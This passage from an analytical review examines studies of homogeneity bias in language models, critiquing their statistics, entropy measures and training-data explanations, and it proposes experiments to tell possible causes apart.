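| Top-p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Lee concludes that the bias persists across most settings, but that a higher temperature or a lower top-p can reduce the racial gap. The persistence is well supported for gender, but the reduction in the racial gap is doubtful, partly because a higher temperature increases randomness while a lower top-p decreases it.

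The table also includes the same experiment twice, since both default rows use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. The gender gap was 0.43 both times, but the racial gap was 0.25 in one run and 0.16 in the other. If the reported standard errors of 0.0018 were right, a difference of 0.09 would almost never occur by chance. But they count pairs of stories as independent, even though each story appears in many pairs. With about 750 stories per group, correcting for this would multiply the standard errors by at most about 27, to about 0.05, which would make the difference unremarkable. The racial gaps at temperatures of 1.5 and 2 would then be no larger than about one standard error, so the apparent reversal at 2 could be chance.

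The two least random settings also give different racial gaps, 0.33 at a temperature of 0 and 0.09 at a top-p of 0.2. They should produce similar stories, because the model always picks the most likely token at a temperature of 0, and at a top-p of 0.2 it does so whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%. With so little randomness, the 50 stories about each face are probably nearly identical. Each group would then have only about 15 distinct stories, and a few changes among them could shift the result considerably.

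High temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 90%, and a thousand unsuitable ones have 0.01% each. At a temperature of 2, the sensible token's probability falls to about 9%. If this happens often, the text soon becomes incoherent. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), which also ran GPT-4o mini at temperatures up to 2, therefore checked every output for gibberish and fluency. Lee describes no such check. The stories became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, then more alike at 2, possibly because the encoder places garbled texts close together.

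Even when the text holds up, temperature can't change which of two tokens is more likely. Their odds are

*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ = exp((*z*ᵢ - *z*ⱼ) / *T*),

so a higher temperature brings the odds closer to even but never reverses them. *B-score* (2025), a study of bias in repeated answers, illustrates this with random digits. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o still chose 7 about 40% of the time, although an even choice would give 10%. A model that favors stories about overcoming hardship for one group may likewise keep favoring them at any temperature that leaves the text readable.

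D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid meaningfully increased the overall variety of their stories. They compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the models' stories were consistently more alike.

### Certainty about the next word

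Lee and Jeon examined whether homogeneity bias comes from the probabilities a model uses to draw each token. If these probabilities are concentrated on fewer tokens when a character is Black, the model's stories about Black characters should vary less. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a draw is, should then be lower for those stories.

The first version of the paper tested this with 60 faces and 50 stories per face, calculating the entropy at each of the first 50 tokens. The table shows the average difference in bits per token. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

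| Model | Black compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | -0.039* | -0.022* |
| Llama 3.2 11B | -0.055* | -0.087* |
| GPT-4o mini | -0.006 | +0.008 |
| Ovis1.6 9B | +0.019* | -0.003 |

The results for the first two models fit the hypothesis, although the differences are small. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.07 bits for White faces, and its racial difference is less than 4%. GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference, and Ovis1.6, an open vision-language model, was less certain about Black characters, contrary to the hypothesis.

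GPT-4o mini is the most informative case because Lee measured similarity in the same model, using faces from the same database. At the default settings, its stories about women were 0.43 standard deviations more alike than its stories about men. Yet its entropy was, if anything, slightly higher for women, so a sizable gap in similarity can exist without lower entropy.

The revised version reached the same result in a broader test of six models. Texts about Black people and women were more alike in most of the models, but entropy mostly wasn't lower for those texts. The paper had originally proposed next-word certainty as an explanation, but the revised version rejects it.

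### Variety within and between scenarios

The entropy test is less conclusive than it appears because entropy measures how much a story can vary within one scenario, while the revised study's similarity measure compares stories from different scenarios. An identity in the prompt could give stories from different scenarios a common theme without lowering the entropy within each scenario.

Suppose a study has two templates, one about a dinner and one about a job interview, and each leads to two equally likely plots.

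| Group | Plots from the dinner template | Plots from the interview template |
|---|---|---|
| A | A burnt meal, or an unexpected guest | A missed train, or a salary dispute |
| B | A grandmother's advice, or a hard childhood | A grandmother's advice, or a hard childhood |

The entropy within each template is 1 bit for both groups. But stories from different templates never share a plot in group A, while in group B they share one half the time. In general,

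*H*(plot) = *H*(plot | template) + *I*(plot; template).

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the plot that remains once the template is known. The second, called mutual information, is how much knowing the template reduces uncertainty about the plot. Group A has 1 + 1 = 2 bits of variety, and group B has 1 + 0 = 1 bit. Measuring entropy within a template captures only the first term, which is 1 bit for both groups, so it would miss the entire difference between them.

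There are signs that models draw on a person's race when they write about an image. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) pooled texts about Black subjects across ten images and compared them with the corresponding texts about White subjects. Words such as "troubled", "low-income" and "overcome" were more typical of the texts about Black subjects, whose backstories tended to involve a difficult childhood. For a picture of a runner, the model LLaVA invented a man called Zavier who had grown up in a poor neighborhood. Running has no particular connection with poverty, so the theme seems to have come from the runner's race rather than the scene.

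Some of Lee and Jeon's templates, such as a story about family traditions, can lead a model to write about a character's heritage. Several such templates could make one group's texts more similar. The gap might be smaller with templates about topics such as flat tires and lost keys.

Average entropy can also miss a large loss of variety within a single scenario. If one early word determines the plot, a choice among ten equally likely plots has an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a choice between two has 1 bit. Averaged over 50 tokens, that 2.3-bit difference is only 0.046 bits per token, about the size of GPT-4 Turbo's racial difference.

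Averaging can also cancel out opposite differences at the start and end of a story. In Lee and Jeon's analysis by token position, GPT-4o mini's entropy began 0.030 bits lower for Black characters. The difference shrank by about 0.001 bits per token and reversed after about 31 tokens, which is why the average over the whole story is close to zero. This would matter if the first words mostly decide what the story is about.

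Entropy also counts two wordings of the same idea as different outcomes, so a model may have high token entropy even when its answers are similar in content. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured a model's token entropy before and after training on people's preferences between answers. The trained model kept 66% of the original entropy, but its complete answers became far less varied. For 40% of the questions in one test, ten separate answers fell into a single cluster based on shared phrases.

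The cutoff at 20 tokens matters less often, but it could be important at positions where the most tokens are plausible. If 5% of the probability is spread evenly over a thousand rarer tokens, they contribute 0.71 bits of entropy, eight times the largest difference in the table. At most positions, the rare tokens probably contribute much less. The probability of differentiation largely avoids this problem because it gives rare outcomes less weight.

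A better test would collect perhaps ten texts for each template and group, or 8,000 per model. Researchers could then compare similarity within and across templates. A gap only across templates would suggest that identity overrides the scenario. A gap within templates would mean that the model writes a narrower range of stories about one group even when the scenario is fixed. Measuring entropy over plots rather than tokens could help confirm this.

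### Models released since mid-2025

No published study appears to have tested homogeneity bias, by comparing within-group diversity between groups, on a model released after mid-2025. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and Gemma 3, the newest model Lutz and colleagues tested this way, came out that March. Zhong and colleagues included GPT-5.1 in their survey simulations but did not report results for separate groups.

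Studies of newer models cover related problems. D K and Hatzel found that the most advanced models in particular converge on a generic story, though this general uniformity is not homogeneity bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* also found that larger models tended to write more similar stories. When prompts gave no personality traits, word-based similarity ranged from 0.047 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to 0.168 for GPT-4o mini.

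Stereotypical associations, a separate problem, have not decreased in newer models either. In the Straattaal test by Oldenhof and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the most biased models.

Some of the existing designs won't transfer easily to newer models. When Lee and Jeon showed faces to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for an updated version of their 2024 paper, it declined to write about the person and offered a story about an unrelated character instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts temperatures only up to 1, which rules out the upper half of Lee's range. The thirty-word text prompts from 2023 don't need a picture or an unusual temperature, so they could be used to compare ChatGPT's old results directly with those of a current model.

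## What the measurements say about training data

Homogeneity bias may be a sign of poor coverage, meaning that the training text about a group is scarce or repetitive, but scarce text is only one of at least four causes that would produce the same measurements. For example, a model that keeps telling one story about Asian American women may have learned from few stories about them. Companies rarely publish their training text, so this explanation is hard to check directly.

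### Four causes of the same result

Scarcity means the training data contains so few texts about a group that the model has few plots and characters to recombine. Selective naming means writers state the identity mostly when identity is the subject, though text about the group may be plentiful and varied. A prompt that contains the label then leads the model toward the narrower set of texts that state the identity. Stereotyping means the training data contains plenty of text about the group, but most of it repeats the same few themes.

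Post-training could also be responsible. Developers first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it on sample answers and on judgments about which answers are better. Post-training could push stories about some groups toward one safe plot, however varied the pretraining text was.

Suppose a model's stories about one group divide evenly among work, family, travel, love and hardship, so the probability of differentiation is 0.80. Of its stories about another group, 60% are about hardship and 10% are about each of the other subjects, so the probability is 0.60. The table shows four ways to reach this result, assuming a model reproduces the mix of subjects in the text it draws on.

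| Cause | Training text about the second group | Why 60% of the stories concern hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 10 texts | Six of the ten happen to concern hardship |
| Selective naming | 1,000 texts, 200 on each subject | Writers state the identity in 180 of the hardship texts but in only 30 on each other subject |
| Stereotyping | 1,000 texts | 600 of them concern hardship |
| Post-training | 1,000 texts, 200 on each subject | Later training multiplies the odds of hardship over each other subject by six |

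Cosines, word counts and the probability of differentiation use only the finished stories, so they can't distinguish these cases, and neither can next-word entropy. Low measured diversity therefore doesn't establish that the training data has poor coverage, since the training text is plentiful and varied in the examples of selective naming and post-training.

How a developer should fix the problem depends on its cause. Collecting more text should help with scarcity, but more text of the same kind would not reduce stereotyping. If post-training caused the narrowing, collecting more text of any kind would not help much.

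### Small groups and women

Lee and colleagues proposed two of these causes for their ChatGPT results. One is that groups that appear more often in the training data give the model more varied examples to learn from. The other is that the data may reflect the outlook of dominant groups, who tend to describe subordinate groups by a few traits. They predicted from the first cause that ChatGPT might portray groups smaller than the ones they tested, such as Native Americans, Middle Eastern Americans and nonbinary people, even more uniformly.

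Lutz and colleagues' later results only partly fit this prediction. They found low variety for nonbinary and Middle Eastern people, but also for Hispanic people, who make up about a fifth of the US population. The nonbinary result also fits selective naming, because writers who call someone nonbinary are often writing about gender. The words that marked nonbinary personas in Cheng and colleagues' work included "gender" and "identity".

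A group's population is only a rough guide to how much text there is about it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which proposes using small models to test changes to training data with less compute, compares ethnic terms in BERT's training text and in a much smaller collection. In both, terms for White people were the most overrepresented, followed by terms for Black people, with terms for Asian people far behind. If the number of mentions determined how varied a model's texts were, texts about Asian Americans should be clearly more uniform than texts about African Americans. But in the ChatGPT experiment, texts about African Americans were at least as uniform under all seven encoder settings. ChatGPT learned from different text, so this is only weak evidence against scarcity as the explanation.

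The scarcity explanation is harder to apply to women, who are half the population and a common subject in any large collection of text, even if men appear more often. Scarcity should therefore produce a small gender gap and larger racial gaps. The ChatGPT experiment fits this pattern, but in GPT-4o mini's stories about pictures, the gender gap was larger than the racial gap at the default settings. Repeated names may have widened that gender gap, but a shortage of text about women is unlikely to explain it.

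### A White cartoonist

The main evidence on naming comes from Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They took three sets of sentence templates and inserted a label for one of six groups (American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander or White), leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Models then classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive.

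| Dataset | Sentences | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3,300 | Equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive sentences | "It was a splendid show of White heritage" |
| NS-Prompts | 48,840 | Neutral job descriptions from Wikipedia | "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" |
| Regard | 5,555 | Short descriptions of a person, of all three kinds | A White person "was a pimp" |

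The researchers fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 11,855 sentences with known sentiment, training each model five times. They list ten models but also report results for an eleventh, OPT-13B. They also tested six models, including Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the Amazon sentences by prompting alone.

The main measure is the share of neutral or positive sentences that a model wrongly calls negative. A group's gap is its error rate minus the average rate for the six groups. For example, if a model made this error on 12% of the White sentences and 7% on average, the White gap would be 5 percentage points. The same calculation gives each group's gap for sentences that a model wrongly calls positive.

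On the Amazon sentences, most of the fine-tuned models wrongly called those about White people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly called those sentences positive less often. On the job descriptions, only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models clearly made more negative errors about White people, but every model made fewer positive errors about them. The Regard results were similar, with smaller gaps.

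Kohankhaki and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, averaged over the three datasets. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B to 21 for Llama 2 13B for negative errors, and from 9 to 15 points for positive errors. White sentences had either the highest or lowest error rate 58% of the time for negative errors and 100% for positive errors. If all six groups were equally likely to be at one of these two extremes, the figure would be 33%.

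The prompted models generally showed the same pattern for White and African American sentences, though with more uncertainty. Their accuracy ranged from 43% for one OPT prompt to 92% for Qwen2.5, compared with 33% for guessing. The word "heterosexual" had a similar effect to "White", and labels for men did too, though less reliably. These identities also usually go unstated, so the result is less likely to be specific to race.

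The researchers conjecture that "White" rarely describes a person in training text, and that sentences including it are therefore unfamiliar to the models. They did not test sentences without a label. Suppose a model wrongly calls 8% of sentences negative when they have no label, 8% when the label is "White", and 4% with each of the other five labels. The White gap is then 3.3 points, even though adding "White" did not change the error rate. The researchers propose comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" in future work, but note that a model would probably treat the unlabeled CEO as a mixture of groups.

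Rarity alone is also a doubtful explanation. "Pacific Islander cartoonist" must be a rarer phrase than "White cartoonist", yet the White sentences stood out. Selective naming may have more effect through the contexts in which writers use a label than through how rarely they use it. People often write about "White heritage" when discussing racism or white nationalism, so a model could learn to associate the phrase with negative text however often it appears.

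The choice of group terms could also affect the result. In each dataset, the American Indian group has exactly three times as many sentences as the White group, which suggests that the datasets use three terms for American Indian people and one for White people. Repeating the test with "Caucasian" and "European American" would show whether the result depends on the word "White".

The experiment measures sentiment, not diversity, so it supports only the general idea that stating a usually unstated identity can have odd effects. Selective naming is also a poor explanation for the racial gap in ChatGPT's stories. If it were the main cause, "White American" should narrow the stories most, because writers name that identity so selectively, but those stories were the most varied. Either another cause outweighed this effect, or ChatGPT treated "a White American man" much like "a man".

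### Counting documents about 110 cultures

A more direct test of scarcity counts how often each group appears in training text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, did this for 110 countries and regions. They prompted GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B with text such as "My neighbor is Algerian" to generate the neighbor's likely dinner, clothes or favorite music. They collected 100 completions per country for each of eight topics and counted the different answers associated with each country. They then counted the documents in RedPajama, a public re-creation of Llama's training data, that mention both the country and the topic.

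To compare the two counts, they used Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of countries. If the country with more documents also has more different answers in a share *c* of the pairs, then, ignoring ties,

τ = 2*c* - 1.

A τ of 0.35 means that the two counts agree on the order of about 68% of pairs, and a τ of -0.30 means they agree on only 35%. If the scarcity explanation is right, τ should be positive.

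| Model | Topics with a positive τ | Lowest τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0 of 8 | -0.30 (statue on the front door) | -0.09 (food) |
| Mistral 7B | 6 of 8 | -0.21 (favorite show or film) | 0.35 (exercise routine) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 8 | -0.32 (favorite show or film) | 0.03 (favorite music) |

The researchers conclude that training data plays an important role in what models know about cultures, and cite correlations "as high as 0.35". But 17 of the 24 values are negative. With 110 independent countries, chance would produce a τ beyond about ±0.13 only 5% of the time, so random variation is unlikely to explain the conflict between Llama 2 and Mistral. The researchers suspect that an adjustment they made only to Mistral's results caused it. RedPajama is also not the exact training data of any of the three models.

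The amount of training text about a group could also raise or lower the variety of a model's answers. A model trained on a great deal of text about Italian food may keep answering "pizza" and "pasta", while one trained on little text about a country's food may guess widely. Poor coverage could therefore make a group look more varied than it should, so high measured diversity would not be proof of good coverage.

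OLMo 7B's training text, a collection called Dolma, is public, so studying it doesn't require substitute data. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used Dolma to trace the model's answers about food and clothing in the same 110 cultures. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and searched Dolma for documents that could have taught the model to link an item, such as miso soup, with a culture. A document counted only if the item and the culture appeared close together and other cultures did not dominate it.

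For each item, the researchers calculated the share of its documents that supported a link with each culture. They called the item "memorized" for a culture if that culture's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For items that appeared with five or fewer cultures, they used a simpler rule.

Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorized items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorized items. The model also used more dishes from other cultures when it wrote about cultures with little text. These results support a link between the amount of text about a culture and what a model can produce about it. But the method probably creates part of the correlation, since a culture that appears in more documents has more chances of having supporting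 documents for any dish.

On average, memorized items made up only 4% of food responses and less than 1% of clothing responses. Generic items such as chicken, rice and T-shirts made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. The memorized share of food responses ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico.

A larger share of memorized dishes doesn't guarantee more varied answers. Suppose a model names four generic dishes equally often for one culture, so the probability of differentiation is 0.75. For another culture, 42% of the answers are memorized dishes and the rest divide evenly among the same four generic ones. If the memorized answers divide evenly among ten dishes, the probability is 0.90. If they are all tacos, it is 0.74, slightly lower than for the culture with no memorized dishes.

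Counting mentions also misses much of the text about demographic groups whose identity usually goes unstated. A document about an ordinary dinner in Ohio, for example, may never call anyone American or White. The counts therefore depend on both how much text concerns a group and how often writers name it. To measure coverage alone, researchers would have to identify the people in each document by other means, such as names, photographs or biographical records.

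### Stereotypes in the training text

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for stereotyping in more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy", and recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

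They then checked whether these preferences matched the training text, using pointwise mutual information. For two words *x* and *y*, it is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The fraction divides how often the words appear together by how often they would do so by chance. Subtracting the value for "Italy" and "diligent" from the value for "Italy" and "lazy" shows which pairing the text favors. From 2,000 training steps onward, models more strongly preferred stereotypes that their training text favored, even after adjustments for word frequency and sentence length.

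In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. Changing the source of the text had little consistent effect. Across models trained on different mixtures of two large collections, the overall share of stereotyped choices on one test ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, with no steady trend. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to an even split on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

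This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from the words that occur together in their training text, but it doesn't show that stereotypes reduce variety. A model could have strong associations with two groups, but a dozen for the first and only one for the second, and comparing two fixed sentences would not reveal this difference. A closer test would be to count how many themes the training text connects with each group and see whether that number predicts the variety of the model's stories.

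### Variety lost in post-training

Post-training can remove most of the variety in a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this with versions of OLMo 3 that share their pretraining. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated the average cosine distance between the answers. The table shows how much each stage of training changed this distance, as a percentage of its value in the pretrained model.

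| Version | Training on sample answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | -7 | 93% |

The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost most of its variety when it learned from sample answers by just two other models. Turning off its reasoning did not restore the variety. RL-Zero learned only from rewards, such as those for correct solutions to math problems, without training on sample or preferred answers.

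In creative writing, the average distance fell from 0.54 in the pretrained model to about 0.20 in the finished Think and Instruct versions. Yet Think's vocabulary became much more varied, so counting words would not have revealed the loss of variety. A judge model preferred the finished versions' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the pretrained model's. Developers may therefore accept some loss of variety in return for better writing.

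A general loss of this kind is not homogeneity bias, which is a difference between groups. Suppose the average distance in a pretrained model is 0.54 for stories about one group and 0.50 for stories about another. If post-training leaves 37% of each, the distances fall to 0.20 and 0.185, and the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.015. The gap might not shrink when measured in standard deviations, because the spread of the scores could fall as well. Post-training widens the gap in distance only if stories about one group lose considerably more of it than stories about the other.

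The loss could plausibly be greater for some demographic groups than others, because people who write or rate sample answers may be more cautious about stories with minority characters and favor the same uplifting ending. Dhingra also cites findings that the models used to score answers during safety training penalize African American English. But Karouzos and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, and they call for tests that would show whose perspectives disappear.

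Their results are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues because post-training could greatly narrow a model's range of answers while leaving the stereotypes from pretraining mostly intact. If so, when a model writes many similar stories about minority characters, their theme might come from the pretraining text and their repetitiveness from post-training.

### An experiment to separate the causes

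Lee and colleagues suggested training two models that differ only in whether their training text is balanced by race or gender, then comparing their homogeneity bias. This would be much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers would control the data. But balancing the text can change several things at once. Repeating existing texts about a group adds quantity but no variety, while collecting new ones may also change how often writers state the group's identity. If the bias disappeared, researchers would know that the data mattered but not which change to it was responsible. If the bias remained, stereotyping in the text could still be the cause, since a balanced collection can contain a thousand varied texts about one group and a thousand similar ones about another.

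A better experiment would change one feature at a time. Researchers could invent two nationalities that appear nowhere else in the training data and add documents about them. The first nationality would always have 10,000 documents, spread evenly over many subjects, with the nationality stated equally often in each subject. The documents about the second would differ between versions of the training data. Distinctive surnames would identify the second nationality's people even where a document doesn't state their nationality.

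| Texts about the second nationality | Stories when the prompt states the nationality | Stories when the prompt gives only a surname |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the first | Varied | Varied |
| Only 100 texts | Uniform, if scarcity narrows stories | Uniform, if scarcity narrows stories |
| Nationality stated mostly in texts about hardship | Uniform | Varied |
| Most texts about hardship | Uniform | Uniform |

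Because the researchers would know each model's training data, they could distinguish scarcity from stereotyping even when the stories looked equally uniform. They could also test all eight combinations of the three changes to see whether, for example, scarcity makes stereotyping worse.

Each version would need several training runs with different random starting points. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten such runs of one model, the overall share of stereotyped choices on one test varied by only 4 percentage points, but the share for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. If each version had only one run, researchers could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the data. With five runs for each of the eight combinations, they could test each change by comparing 20 models with 20 others. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be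 about a third of the standard deviation between runs (√(2/20) = 0.32).

Training 40 large models would be very expensive. Cost was part of the reason Kohankhaki and colleagues left to future work a related test, in which identities would be stated consistently throughout the training text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* offers evidence that small models can develop biases similar to BERT's. Small models may not write coherent stories, but they could complete sentences with one word, and the probability of differentiation would measure how varied those words are.

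Invented nationalities are less useful for studying post-training, because the people who write and rate sample answers have no attitudes toward them. Researchers could instead give the saved versions of OLMo 3 the same prompts about real groups and measure the gap after each training stage. The pretrained version continues text rather than following instructions, so the prompts should be story openings that every version can continue. The finished versions may also refuse the prompts. For *CULTURE-GEN*, Li and colleagues tried the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral but got no valid answers about the neighbor because of the models' safeguards.
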